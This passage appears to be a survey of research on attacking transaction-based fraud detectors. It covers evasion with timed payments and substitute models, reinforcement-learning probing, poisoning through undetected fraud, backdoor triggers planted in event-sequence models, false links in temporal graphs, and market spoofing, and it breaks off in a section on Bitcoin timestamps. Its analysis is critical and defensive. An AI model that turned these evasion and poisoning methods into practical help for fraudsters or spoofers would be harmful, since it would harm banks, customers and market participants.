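Concealment protected the systems with two and five boosting models much less. None of the attacks used the scores of either complete system, yet both performed much worse under an attack guided by the single boosting model. Attackers who have a similar model may not need the real one, and boosting models on transaction totals are common enough that an attacker could guess the type.

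The filtered system never fell below 0.715, but it was protected by secrecy as well as the filter, since none of the seven attacks used its scores. The result therefore doesn't show whether the filter protects better than secrecy, or how the system would do if an attacker obtained the filter and searched for harmful transactions that pass it. The filter had also trained on examples from a range of attacks, which gave it an advantage against similar ones. A fair test would give the attacker the entire system, including the filter.

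The averaged GRU came closest to being tested this way. A gradient attack directly on this model reduced its ROC AUC only from 0.713 to 0.698. The drop may be small because the attack was weak, since random sampling makes gradients less reliable. The paper doesn't report results for the stronger step-by-step search using this model's own scores. On the data about clients leaving, the averaged GRU's ROC AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.593 after five changes that the attacker had worked out on the ordinary GRU.

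On these results, a bank should keep its model secret, and it loses nothing by doing so. The comparison between the system with five boosting models and the one with the filter suggests that the bank should also filter, in case an attacker builds a good substitute for the model.

### When the order of transactions hardly matters

Zaytsev and colleagues also report that shuffling the transactions did not hurt accuracy, and conclude that a model can safely ignore their order. Their evidence is weak. It comes from the averaged GRU, which did slightly better than the ordinary one on clean data, but averaging several predictions often improves accuracy whether or not the input is shuffled. Other studies have since tested the idea more directly.

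In *EBES*, Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues (2024) trained models on correctly ordered sequences, then shuffled all but the last event in each test sequence. On the largest bank dataset, where the task was to predict which products a client would buy, a GRU's ROC AUC fell by 0.1 percent. Its accuracy in predicting age groups fell by 1.2 percent. Retraining the GRU without time information lowered its ROC AUC on the product task by 0.9 percent, and shuffling the events as well increased the drop to 1.0 percent. Time was therefore more useful than order, but neither helped much.

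Forecasts of future transactions show the same pattern. In *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data*, Surkov, Osin and colleagues (2025) measured how shuffling affects perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. Shuffling raised perplexity by 2 to 27 percent on four bank and retail datasets, but made it five times as high on Shakespeare's works and thirteen times as high on data from the shopping site Taobao. On the bank data, the best forecasts came from a model that predicts how often each type of event will occur among the next 32 events, but not their order.

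This may help explain why PERMTPP, the attack that reorders events, did much more damage on Taobao than on other datasets when it had no access to the model. But the effect of reordering also depends on the task. When Osin and colleagues used a GRU to predict whether a Taobao customer would make a purchase, shuffling the history lowered its ROC AUC by only 0.7 percent.

*MLEM* (2024) also found that shuffling events had little effect on most predictions about a whole sequence, and suggests that the models treat a history as an unordered collection of events. Similarly, in *ETH-TraceBench* (2026), a model that classified transactions on the Ethereum blockchain gained no consistent advantage from seeing the events inside each transaction in their true order.

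This makes timing less useful to an attacker. If a model uses only the number and total of purchases for each merchant code, moving a payment by an hour or a week doesn't change its output, provided the payment stays within the period the model covers. Adding a purchase still changes the totals. The single boosting model in the competition relied largely on such summaries, and ten chosen transactions were enough to break it.

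A model that performs well under random shuffling may still fail on an order chosen by an attacker. In the competition, ten random changes hardly affected the GRU, while ten chosen ones cut its ROC AUC almost in half. Only a model that doesn't use the order at all is safe from reordering. Shuffling also leaves each transaction's recorded time unchanged. The GRU in the competition used the hour and weekday, so shifting a payment's time could change the model's input even if the order stayed the same.

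The bank tasks in these studies were also about lasting traits and habits, such as a client's age group or favourite products. Timing may matter far more for fraud, which can unfold within minutes.

### Transaction models in use in 2025 and 2026

Large payment companies now train models on raw transaction histories, and these models use the order and timing of transactions. Revolut's PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion timed events in 26 million user records. Visa has developed at least two models. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes one trained on billions of transactions, and *TREASURE* (2025) describes another that learns from temporal patterns in consumer behaviour. According to *CADENCE* (2026), TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions to predict the details of each cardholder's next one. The Brazilian bank Nubank's model, presented in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025),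 processes transactions in chronological order and uses long histories to pick up seasonal spending.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the payment company Ant International, gives the most detailed account of such a model in operation. The company has used the model to score card payments since June 2026. The model uses the histories of the user, the card and the device, and represents each event by its amount, its categories and the time elapsed. It combines these histories with summary features and a map of connections between users.

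Ant compared the new model with two existing ones by randomly assigning transactions to the three. One of the existing models, still in use in 2026, used gradient-boosted trees, an older approach. In the stage where each model decided which payments to block, the new one reduced chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, by 28 percent relative to the trees. In an offline test, removing the transaction histories lowered the new model's average precision from 3.9 to 1.1 percent. This shows that the histories matter, but because the test removed the events altogether, it does not show how much of their value comes from order and timing.

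There are few public tests of how these models respond to manipulation. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested PRAGMA with missing data, because the newest events sometimes reach the model late. They removed recent events within a time window long enough to cover 99.9 percent of the usual delays. Precision and recall in fraud detection fell by no more than 0.2 percent, and the measures for credit scoring by no more than 0.9 percent. These results suggest that PRAGMA tolerates delayed data, but the test did not simulate an attacker, who would choose which events to add or withhold.

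In the smallest version of PRAGMA, adding account information, such as the account's age and region, to the transaction history raised fraud recall by 86 percent and precision by 47 percent, relative to a model given only events. Added purchases can't change an account's age, so a model that relies partly on such information might be harder to mislead, although this experiment didn't involve an attack.

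### What fraudsters do on a payment platform

Han and colleagues distinguish two kinds of behaviour among fraudsters on Ant's platform. In the first, account nurturing, fraudsters build up ordinary-looking activity before misusing the account. This is the real-world counterpart of adding purchases in laboratory attacks, though the fraudsters presumably rely on experience instead of gradients. In the second, they change the card, the device or the timing after a rejection to get past the controls.

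In one example, a fraudster whose payment had been rejected tried another card on the same device and internet address. After a second rejection, the fraudster changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. In a group of histories dominated by this kind of behaviour, the typical time between a rejection and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in most of the others. A model that ignored time could not use this clue, but a fraudster could remove it by waiting longer between attempts.

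The researchers examined 2,880 histories, including legitimate ones that looked similar, and found that the model represents the two kinds of fraud largely separately. They don't report how many nurtured accounts the model catches or how often nurturing succeeds. The case study confirms that people build up misleading histories in practice, but it can't show whether two purchases are enough, as they often were in the 2021 experiments.

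Ant has also looked for ways to train its detectors on new tactics. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PaySeqGen, a program that infers fraudsters' apparent preferences in each situation from how they respond when a payment fails or succeeds, then uses them to generate new fraud sequences. The company adds these sequences to the detector's training data. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the examples are meant to imitate real fraudsters rather than exploit the model's weakest point. According to the paper, it did better than other ways of generating examples, and a test in the live payment system confirmed that it was effective.

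An independent comparison of such defences would need to account for what an attacker can do in practice. *FraudBench* (2026) tests fraud models, including the tree-based ones common in production, under three sets of rules. The first lets the attack change anything, the second discards impossible changes afterwards, and the third permits only feasible changes from the start. For added purchases, the third would require the attacker to leave past transactions unchanged, pay for every new one and work without access to the bank's model. The 2021 black-box tests that added purchases at the end of the history come close to meeting these conditions, except that the attacker already had labelled histories.

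## Timed payments and poisoned training data in fraud detection

A loan applicant can spend weeks adding purchases to their own history, but a thief with a stolen card or banking password starts with someone else's history and can usually choose little more than when to pay and how much. Those choices can still affect detection, because many fraud detectors work from counts and sums computed from the history, and every new payment changes them.

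### Counts and sums over time windows

For a payment at time t, the total over a window of length w is

S(t, w) = Σ aᵢ, for all payments with t − w < tᵢ ≤ t

where aᵢ is the amount of a payment and tᵢ its time. The count for the same window adds 1 for each payment instead of the amount. Suppose someone makes three payments of €100, and the detector evaluates the last one.

| Times of the payments | Count, 1 hour | Sum, 1 hour | Count, 1 day | Sum, 1 day |
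|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, 10:20, 10:40 | 3 | €300 | 3 | €300 |
| 10:00, 13:00, 16:00 | 1 | €100 | 3 | €300 |

Spreading out the payments changes the hourly features but not the daily ones, so banks combine windows of different lengths. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used windows from one hour to 30 days. It also grouped payments by recipient and by internet address, and recorded whether the recipient was new, which a thief can't hide by changing the time or amount of a payment.

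Window features also hinder standard gradient attacks, because they could choose feature values that no set of payments can produce, such as a daily total lower than the hourly total. The attacker has to find real payments that result in harmless-looking features when the bank combines them with the victim's earlier payments.

### Testing payments on a substitute detector

Carminati and colleagues solve this by working forwards from payments to features. Their attacker trains a substitute model, proposes payments, computes the features each would have, and discards any payment the substitute classifies as fraud. To compute the features, the attacker needs the victim's recent payments, because they count towards the same time windows. The researchers assume the attacker has a month of these payments, obtained through malware on the victim's device or a stolen banking password.

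The data came from an important banking group and contained only legitimate transactions. The researchers added about 1 percent synthetic frauds to train the detectors. One dataset covers 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the other covers 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. The reported average of 18 transactions in the month the attacker observes counts only customers with more than five a month. Dividing total transactions by customers and months gives about 0.5 a month in the first dataset and 1.6 in the second. A month of spying would therefore reveal very little about most customers, though the bank would also know less about their habits.

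The study compares four attackers:

| Attacker | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the detector's parameters |
| Grey-box | The list of features and a month of the victim's payments |
| Black-box with data | The detector's training data, but no details of the detector |
| Black-box | A month of the victim's payments, and an old or foreign dataset to train the substitute |

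The attacks evaded the detector in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending mainly on which detector the bank used. Carminati and colleagues found that extra knowledge made no significant difference until the attacker knew everything. If that holds elsewhere, a bank gains little by hiding its list of features as long as attackers can obtain similar data and watch their victims. Someone who has only a stolen card number can't watch the victim.

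### Learning from accepted and rejected payments

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for this less informed thief, who knows roughly how the detector works but has neither its parameters nor any training data. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Each action is one payment, and the reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not.

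The method divides the features of a payment into those the attacker can set, such as the amount, those the attacker knows but can't change, and those the attacker doesn't know, such as the customer's past spending. A small neural network receives the known features and outputs a probability distribution for the ones the attacker can set. The method draws a payment from this distribution, submits it, and shifts the distribution towards values the detector accepted.

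The researchers tested their attack on simulated payments, a widely used set of about 250,000 real card payments from September 2013, and artificial clusters of points. The detector was either a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, or a neural network. A fixed rule also rejected any payment with a feature value in the most extreme 10 percent. For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler attack that needs a sample of genuine payments to imitate. The table gives the percentage of payments that the detector accepted.

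| Data and detector | Features the attacker sets | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, forest | All | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulator, forest | Only those of the payment itself | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulator, neural network | All | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulator, neural network | Only those of the payment itself | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
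| Real payments, forest | All | 87 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| Real payments, forest | A quarter | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Real payments, neural network | All | 87 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Real payments, neural network | A quarter | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

The rows where the attacker sets all features are less relevant than the others, because they require an attacker who can freely rewrite the customer's history. In the simulator, the forest caught 82 percent of ordinary frauds and the neural network 81 percent, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have little reason to prefer the forest. But when the attacker could set only the payment's own features, the forest accepted 28 percent of the attacks and the neural network accepted 97 percent.

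The number of cards an attacker uses up while learning also differs greatly between the two models. In this setup, a rejection blocks the card as well as the payment. Against the forest, 4,000 attempts with 28 percent accepted would use up about 2,900 cards, and the success rate would be hardly better than at the start. Against the neural network, the first 300 attempts would use up about 60 cards.

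The results on real payments are harder to interpret because the dataset's publishers had replaced nearly all the original features with mathematical combinations of them. Lunghi and colleagues therefore chose at random which features the attacker could set, but a real fraudster who changed the amount or time of a payment would probably change several of these combinations at once.

The experiment also treats each payment as a separate problem. In practice, a thief who pays twice with the same card raises the hourly payment count for the second payment, and the attack doesn't account for this. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system, partly because a bank may limit how often someone can pay and some features are categories, not numbers.

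They did not test a defence designed to counter the attack. They are working on detectors that rely mainly on features the attacker can't control or doesn't know, an approach that also helped the winning defenders in the 2023 competition.

### Do real fraudsters probe detectors?

Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to adapt their first payment with a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. This supports their assumption that the attacker doesn't know the cardholder's history. It also suggests that most card fraud doesn't begin with the careful imitation in the study by Carminati and colleagues.

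Fraudsters may still adapt after a rejection. In the Ant International case, one got through on the third attempt by trial and error against a live detector. FRAUD-RLA relies on the same principle but uses thousands of attempts. The case doesn't show whether the fraudster used software to choose what to change between attempts.

Outsiders can't easily find out how common such probing is. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) names confidentiality as a significant obstacle to sharing results in this field.

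### Undetected fraud as training data

An accepted fraud can also affect the next version of the detector. Banks retrain detectors on recent payments because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change. If the detector accepts a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the payment enters the training data labelled "genuine", and the attacker has poisoned the data without access to the bank's systems.

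In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested this on almost the same two datasets of bank transfers. Their attacker again watches the victims through malware and tests each payment on a substitute model. After a first successful fraud, the attacker waits for the bank to retrain the detector and then tries larger amounts. Each accepted fraud makes similar payments by that customer seem more normal, so the retrained detector may accept payments the old one would have stopped.

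The attacker trains the substitute model with less weight on older payments, assuming that the bank's detector does something similar. This weighting helps a detector adapt to new habits, but it also gives a recent fraud with a false label more influence than an old genuine payment.

Attackers with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 victims. When attackers had partial or no knowledge, the detector caught them 55 to 91 percent of the time, but often late. Some attacks lasted a couple of months, and the average sum stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 depending on the setup.

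These sums assume that only the detector can stop the fraud, which favours the attacker. A million euros from 30 people is over €33,000 each, and many customers would notice such a loss and call the bank. Their complaints would end the attack and correct the labels. The result applies better to small thefts from inattentive customers, but those would bring in less money. A bank could allow time for complaints before training on a payment as a genuine example, though its detector would then adapt more slowly.

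Paladini and colleagues also propose a defence based on adversarial training. The bank alters random genuine payments to resemble such frauds and runs them through its detector. If the detector accepts an altered payment, the bank labels it "fraud" and adds it to the training data. The bank needs a clean dataset to start from and a general idea of how such attacks work.

| Attacker's knowledge | Effect of the defence on the sum stolen |
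|---|---|
| Partial or none | Down by 32 to 96 percent on average, and in some cases no successful fraud at all |
| Full, including the defence | Down by 18 to 84 percent |

One type of detector, for which human analysts label selected payments, improved less and sometimes got worse. The defence also increased false alarms by 13 to 83 percent.

Two existing defences brought no significant improvement. One removes outliers from the training data, but these frauds aren't outliers because they imitate the victim's normal payments. The researchers modelled the new defence's artificial frauds on the general pattern of their own attack, which gives that defence an advantage.

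### Hidden triggers in transaction histories

Someone who can also change the training labels can plant a backdoor. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, used rare merchant codes as triggers. They added one or two such codes to the end of 10 percent of the training histories and reversed the labels on those histories. Separate triggers pushed the model's prediction in opposite directions.

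The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, and whether the customer was married. None of them was trained to detect fraud, and they used only the order of the merchant codes, not times or amounts. They were also weak predictors, with an accuracy of 55 to 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In the best-hidden version of the attack, the attacker takes a fully trained clean model and changes only the numbers that represent two rare codes. Every model's accuracy on clean histories stayed the same to three decimal places, but the triggers' effectiveness varied widely.

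A trigger that had no effect would still appear to succeed whenever the model was wrong. If the model is right 64 percent of the time, 36 percent of its answers are already what the attacker wants. For two of the four models, a transformer and an LSTM with attention, the table compares the error rate without the trigger to the result with it.

| Task and model | Matches without the trigger (%) | Matches with the trigger (%) |
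|---|---|---|
| Leaving the bank, transformer | 36 | 67 |
| Leaving the bank, LSTM | 38 | 41 |
| Age group, transformer | 36 | 65 |
| Age group, LSTM | 37 | 60 |
| Marital status, transformer | 37 | 84 |
| Marital status, LSTM | 37 | 82 |

The trigger had almost no effect on the LSTM that predicted which customers would leave, but it worked in more than 80 percent of cases on all four models that predicted marital status.

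A second version is more reliable but harder to hide from an inspector. One of its three output layers gives normal answers, another gives the answers the attacker wants, and the third detects the trigger and chooses between them. The third layer was 99 to 100 percent accurate at telling whether a history contained the trigger, and the attacker's layer gave the desired answer in 95 to 100 percent of triggered cases. The third layer is part of the attack, so its accuracy doesn't mean that a bank could detect the trigger equally well.

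Ermilova and colleagues measured concealment by comparing the poisoned model's predictions on clean histories with those of a separate clean model. The three-layer version agreed with the clean model on 81 percent of customers in the first task, 71 percent in the second (age groups) and 89 percent in the third. An ordinary poisoned model did better on age groups, with 75 percent agreement. Two clean models would also disagree on some customers, so a bank would need to know how often that happens before it could treat disagreement as a warning.

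They didn't test a defence. A bank could try adding each merchant code to a sample of histories and checking whether the predictions shift sharply. The data on customers leaving has 344 codes, so testing every single code would take 344 runs, and testing every ordered pair would take about 118,000. More common codes also worked as triggers when the attacker used about three to five of them, and there are far too many such combinations to test.

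The attacks require more access than a customer has. The first version requires control of the model's parameters, and the second requires control of its design, so a dishonest employee or supplier is the most plausible attacker. Outsiders seem unable to carry out even simple data poisoning at the scale of the experiments, which poisoned 10 percent of the data. Undetected fraud does let an outsider introduce false "genuine" labels, but according to Carminati and colleagues, all fraud makes up only 0.1 to 1 percent of typical bank data.

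Detectors that learn only from normal sequences may also be vulnerable. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) derives triggers from normal sequences, which makes them hard to notice, and plants them during training so that abnormal sequences pass as normal. The paper leaves defences to future work.

### False timestamped links between accounts

A payment also connects two accounts, so some models treat the data as a network in which every link has a time, and predict which accounts will interact next. A link to which the model assigns a very low probability could then count as suspicious.

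Lee, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Spear and Shield*, attack such models by adding false links to the data before training. Their method, T-SPEAR, uses a substitute model to find pairs that are unlikely to interact, and links them. Four limits are meant to keep the false links from standing out:

- The number of false links may not exceed a fixed share of the original number.
- Their times follow the same distribution as those of the original links.
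- Both ends of a false link must have been active recently.
- No single account may receive too many false links.

For the second limit, the method estimates how all the original links are distributed over time and draws the false times from this estimate. It then assigns them to the chosen pairs at random, so the timing disguises the attack without strengthening it. The disguise is incomplete because it matches the timing of activity across the whole network, not in each account. An account that has never made a payment on a Sunday could get a false one that day if many other accounts were active.

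The datasets record edits on Wikipedia, actions in online courses, messages in an online community (UCI) and trust ratings between Bitcoin traders, but no bank payments. For each true link, the model ranks the correct partner among 100 wrong ones. The score is 100 divided by the correct partner's rank, averaged over all true links. The table shows the results for the main model when the number of false links was 30 percent of the original number of links.

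| Data | No attack | Random false links | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Online courses | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin | 48.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 | – |

Across all datasets and four models, T-SPEAR lowered the score by an average of 18.9 percent, while adding random links lowered it by 14.7 percent. Most of the damage therefore came from the number of false links rather than the choice of pairs.

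During training, the T-SHIELD defence removes links that the model scores as unlikely and keeps the model's description of each account from changing abruptly. It is well suited to T-SPEAR, which is designed to pick unlikely links. In a bank, however, a customer's first payment to a new landlord might also score low.

*LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) does not use a substitute model. Its attack ranks links by simple measures of importance, deletes the most important ones and replaces them with false links between pairs that had never interacted. It keeps the number of links per account the same and needs to alter only the training data, whereas Lee and colleagues also altered the validation and test data. The datasets, again from outside banking, are Wikipedia, online courses, UCI and Enron emails.

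LORETTA lowered the score by 29.47 percent on average and beat T-SPEAR in most comparisons. The average covers four models and four datasets, except that two of the models ran out of memory on the online course dataset and have no result there.

T-SHIELD made the results much worse in this test. With the defence, the score was about 10 on Wikipedia, compared with 80.5 for a model with neither attack nor defence, and about 6 on UCI. Pal and colleagues explain that only about 30 percent of the links the filter removed were false. If they ranked each partner among 100 others, as Lee and colleagues did, guessing would score about 5, so the model had learned almost nothing. This may be due as much to the filter's settings as to the attack. Pal and colleagues' table of defences doesn't include T-SHIELD on unaltered data, which would help to separate the two causes.

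They also conclude that the attack is practically undetectable, since none of four anomaly detectors scored above 0.7 on both precision (the share of flagged links that are false) and recall (the share of false links that are flagged). But on Wikipedia, a detector called F-FADE had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.15 to 0.30, so it missed most of the false links, but practically every link it flagged was false. An analyst who checked a few of the flagged links would learn that someone had tampered with the data, even if the analyst couldn't repair it.

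Both attacks require write access to the training data. A bank customer can send real payments from their own accounts, but can't create past payments between strangers, as T-SPEAR does, or delete genuine ones, as LORETTA does. An attacker who altered 30 percent of all links would also falsify so many entries that a bank should notice when it reconciles its accounts. An analytics supplier that trains on a copy of the data has no such check unless it compares the copy with the bank's own records.

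## False orders and false timestamps in markets

A trader on an exchange can add misleading events almost for free by placing an order and cancelling it before anyone accepts it, while a bank customer who adds purchases to mislead a model has to pay for them. Regulators call the trader's tactic spoofing. Even the strictest clock rules for trading venues don't prevent it, because the exchange already records the time and size of these orders correctly.

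In blockchains that rely on mining, each new block takes a large amount of computation, so the events are real, but miners write the timestamps themselves and can falsify them.

### An order book with one false bid

An order book lists the offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks) that nobody has accepted yet. The book changes when someone places an order, cancels one or accepts one. Each change is an event, and its mark consists of its type, side, price and size.

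Many traders forecast the price from the order imbalance, which can be measured as the buy side's share of all waiting contracts. If far more people want to buy than to sell, the price will probably rise.

In this invented example, a trader wants to sell 10 soybean futures, which are contracts to deliver soybeans later at a fixed price. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels. The order book starts with buy orders for 40 contracts at 1000 cents per bushel and 60 at 999, and sell orders for 90 contracts at 1002.

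| Second | Event | Contracts to buy | Contracts to sell | Buy side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1 | Trader offers 10 contracts at 1001 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | Trader bids for 300 contracts at 999 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 3.2 | A trading program buys the 10 contracts at 1001 | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 5 | Trader cancels the bid for 300 | 100 | 90 | 53% |

The program buys whenever the buy side's share exceeds 70 percent. Without the false bid, the trader could have sold immediately only at 1000 cents. The extra cent per bushel is worth $50 per contract, or $500 in total. The trader took little risk, because anyone selling during those two seconds would have filled the 40 better bids at 1000 first.

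### A spoofing case in soybean futures

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures markets in the United States. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022) accuses a soybean trader and two firms of spoofing on the Chicago Board of Trade between 2014 and 2019.

On 5 December 2017, for example, the trader had offered 100 contracts at 1012.5 cents in an iceberg order, which shows other traders only part of its size, in this case one contract. At 8:48:37 he bid for 500 contracts at the sixth-best price, increasing the visible bids at the top six prices from 672 to 1,172 contracts. Nine seconds later, others began to buy from his iceberg order, and within about ten more seconds they had bought all 100 contracts. He cancelled the large bid 25 seconds after placing it.

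The trader also used orders for futures to influence the price of options on those futures. On 1 July 2016 he was waiting to buy 20 call options, which give their owner the right to buy futures at a set price. He then offered 100 futures for sale, and one millisecond later someone sold him all 20 options. The trader placed his orders by mouse and keyboard, but only a computer program could have reacted to them that fast.

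The CFTC counts 276 episodes in which he wanted to trade futures, 202 of them successful, and 279 in which he wanted to trade options, 87 of them successful. The complaint doesn't estimate how many of his genuine orders other traders would have accepted without the false orders, so the success counts overstate their effect by an unknown amount.

As evidence of intent, the complaint compares the alleged spoof orders with the trader's other large orders. He typically cancelled the alleged spoof orders after 10 to 12 seconds and the rest after three minutes. Other traders filled less than 1 percent of the contracts in the alleged spoof orders, compared with 10.6 percent in his other large orders. These comparisons are partly circular because the CFTC counted an episode only if he cancelled the large order within 30 seconds, which excluded any order that had been completely filled.

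These are allegations. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in December 2022, but that means only that the claims were detailed enough to proceed. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, a May 2026 order settling another case, cites the ruling. According to the order's findings, which Lebental neither admitted nor denied, he spoofed about 50 times in 2019, usually placing the false orders in Treasury bond futures and the genuine ones in the bond market itself. A monitor that covers only one of the two order books would miss half of the pattern. Lebental paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban.

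### Experiments on trading models

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether an optimiser could find such orders. They used order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares from September and October 2019, recorded every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading. For each moment they computed the size-weighted average of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices, weighting each price by the number of shares at that price. Their models used one minute of these averages to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

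The attacker could add whole shares at any of these prices but could not change the prices, and could commit at most $100,000 to the orders. A simulator kept each added order in the book until a trade took place at its price, and the attack followed the gradient through this simulator. The table shows the results for Ford and Nvidia, where capital is the average needed for a successful attack.

| Stock and model | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Change with random orders (points) | Change with chosen orders (points) | Capital ($) |
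|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66 | −0.27 | −18.00 | 26,808 |
| Ford, plain neural network | 36.56 | −3.44 | −29.34 | 24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40 | −0.86 | −14.64 | 10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15 | +3.32 | −5.17 | 53,805 |
| Nvidia, plain neural network | 35.69 | −1.30 | −8.09 | 49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11 | −1.23 | −1.55 | 5,327 |

The random orders, with a budget of over $2 million, did little harm, so the damage came from the choice of orders rather than their volume. The results for General Electric were similar to those for Ford. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's and traded less, so adding whole shares changed the average only in coarse steps.

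Goldblum and colleagues' models were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The researchers point out that profitable forecasts often beat the baseline by only a few percentage points, but their models were simple test cases that a trading firm would not use.

This attack is also unrealistic, as they acknowledge, because the attacker knows the model and the correct answer, and chooses the first orders of the minute knowing how it will end. The researchers therefore also computed fixed patterns of orders in advance, each designed to produce a chosen forecast on any data, and tested them on other models. The next table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for Ford that a pattern changed to the attacker's chosen forecast.

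| Attacked model | Pattern from the linear model | Pattern from the plain neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Plain neural network | 23.8 | 36.1 |
| LSTM | 31.2 | 40.5 |

The LSTM seemed the most robust of the Ford models when the attack used its own gradients, but it was the easiest to fool with patterns from other models. Its gradients were probably uninformative. A developer who tested it only with gradient attacks would have overestimated its security.

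The pattern that produced a forecast of a fall consisted of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Adding sell orders raises the size-weighted average because it gives more weight to the higher prices. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the models predict a return to normal after such a peak. If the attacker then cancelled the last sell orders, the average would fall and the forecast would be right, even though the price at which people could trade might not have changed.

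A false order can therefore push different forecasters in opposite directions. In the soybean example, the bid for 300 contracts raises the buy side's share from 50 to 80 percent but lowers the size-weighted average from 1000.65 to 999.66 cents. A spoofer must know or guess which of these numbers the other traders' programs use.

The experiment replays historical data, so the other traders never react to the false orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates a whole market in which they can react. The simulated market has 500 agents that trade at random around a private estimate of the value, 500 that trade when the price differs from their estimate, and 10 fast traders that forecast from the order imbalance. Each version with a spoofer ran for 20 simulated market days, and the version without one ran for 200.

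In the simulation, spoofing made money for the spoofer and harmed the traders who relied on the imbalance. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit. Placing them eight price levels deep instead of three made no difference. Because the simulation included traders programmed to respond to the imbalance, these results show more about how spoofing works than about how well it works in a real market.

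*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) assumes an attacker who alters a trading program's incoming data stream rather than placing orders. One small alteration, prepared in advance, could fool three kinds of forecasting model, including models the attacker had no access to. Unlike a spoofer, this attacker risks no money on the exchange but needs a way into the data feed.

### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

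Ordinary traders can't tell that a large bid and a small hidden ask come from the same person, because the public order book shows only totals. Exchanges and regulators can link the orders to accounts, so they can detect spoofing much more easily. But intent is still hard to establish, because an honest trader may also cancel a large order after a few seconds if the price has moved.

Detection research is moving from fixed thresholds to models of how prices respond to orders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses features inspired by marked Hawkes processes as inputs to neural networks. It criticizes an earlier model for ignoring past order flow and assuming that spoofers place their orders optimally. A detector that assumes optimal placement could miss spoofers who place orders poorly.

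In July 2026 a tribunal in Ontario ruled on a trading firm accused of 643 instances of spoofing, some involving traders in different offices. According to Mondaq's *No Oasis For "direct Electronic Access" Clients*, the tribunal found the firm responsible on circumstantial evidence alone. It also held that regulators need only prove that a trader ought to have known the orders were manipulative. The ruling makes patterns in order data more useful as evidence.

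JPMorgan paid a record $920.2 million for spoofing between 2008 and 2016, when its traders placed hundreds of thousands of false orders. The CFTC (2020) found that the bank had failed to stop them despite alerts from its own surveillance system. The profit from a single episode could be small. *JPMorgan and the spoof of July 20th, 2009*, from Wageningen University & Research, describes one in which six false orders of 300 contracts each, placed and cancelled within 8.7 seconds, brought in $3,743.50.

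It is unclear whether spoofing is becoming rarer. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Board of Trade, issued far fewer notices about disruptive trading in 2025, according to Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026). The drop could mean less spoofing, less enforcement or better-hidden spoofing. New cases continue to appear, and *California Trader Admits To $1.3M Securities Spoofing Scheme* (Price, 2026) reports a guilty plea from June 2026.

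### How Bitcoin estimates computing power from timestamps

A blockchain is a shared ledger to which participants add blocks of transactions. In Bitcoin, miners compete to add the next block by trying numbers until one satisfies a condition, and the winner receives new coins. A setting called the difficulty determines how many attempts this takes on average. If miners buy more computers, blocks arrive faster, so the difficulty has to rise to keep the average at one block every ten minutes.

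Nobody reports the total computing power, so the software infers it from how long the last 2,016 blocks took. At the intended rate, they take 14 days:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days / measured span)

If miners make a 14-day period look like 28 days, the software estimates their computing power at half its real value and halves the difficulty. This rule is a simple estimator with no parameters fitted to data. It uses only the timestamps of the first and last blocks in the period.

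Three limits restrict what miners can achieve with false timestamps:

- A block's timestamp must be later than the median of the previous 11.
- Other computers reject a block whose timestamp is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks.
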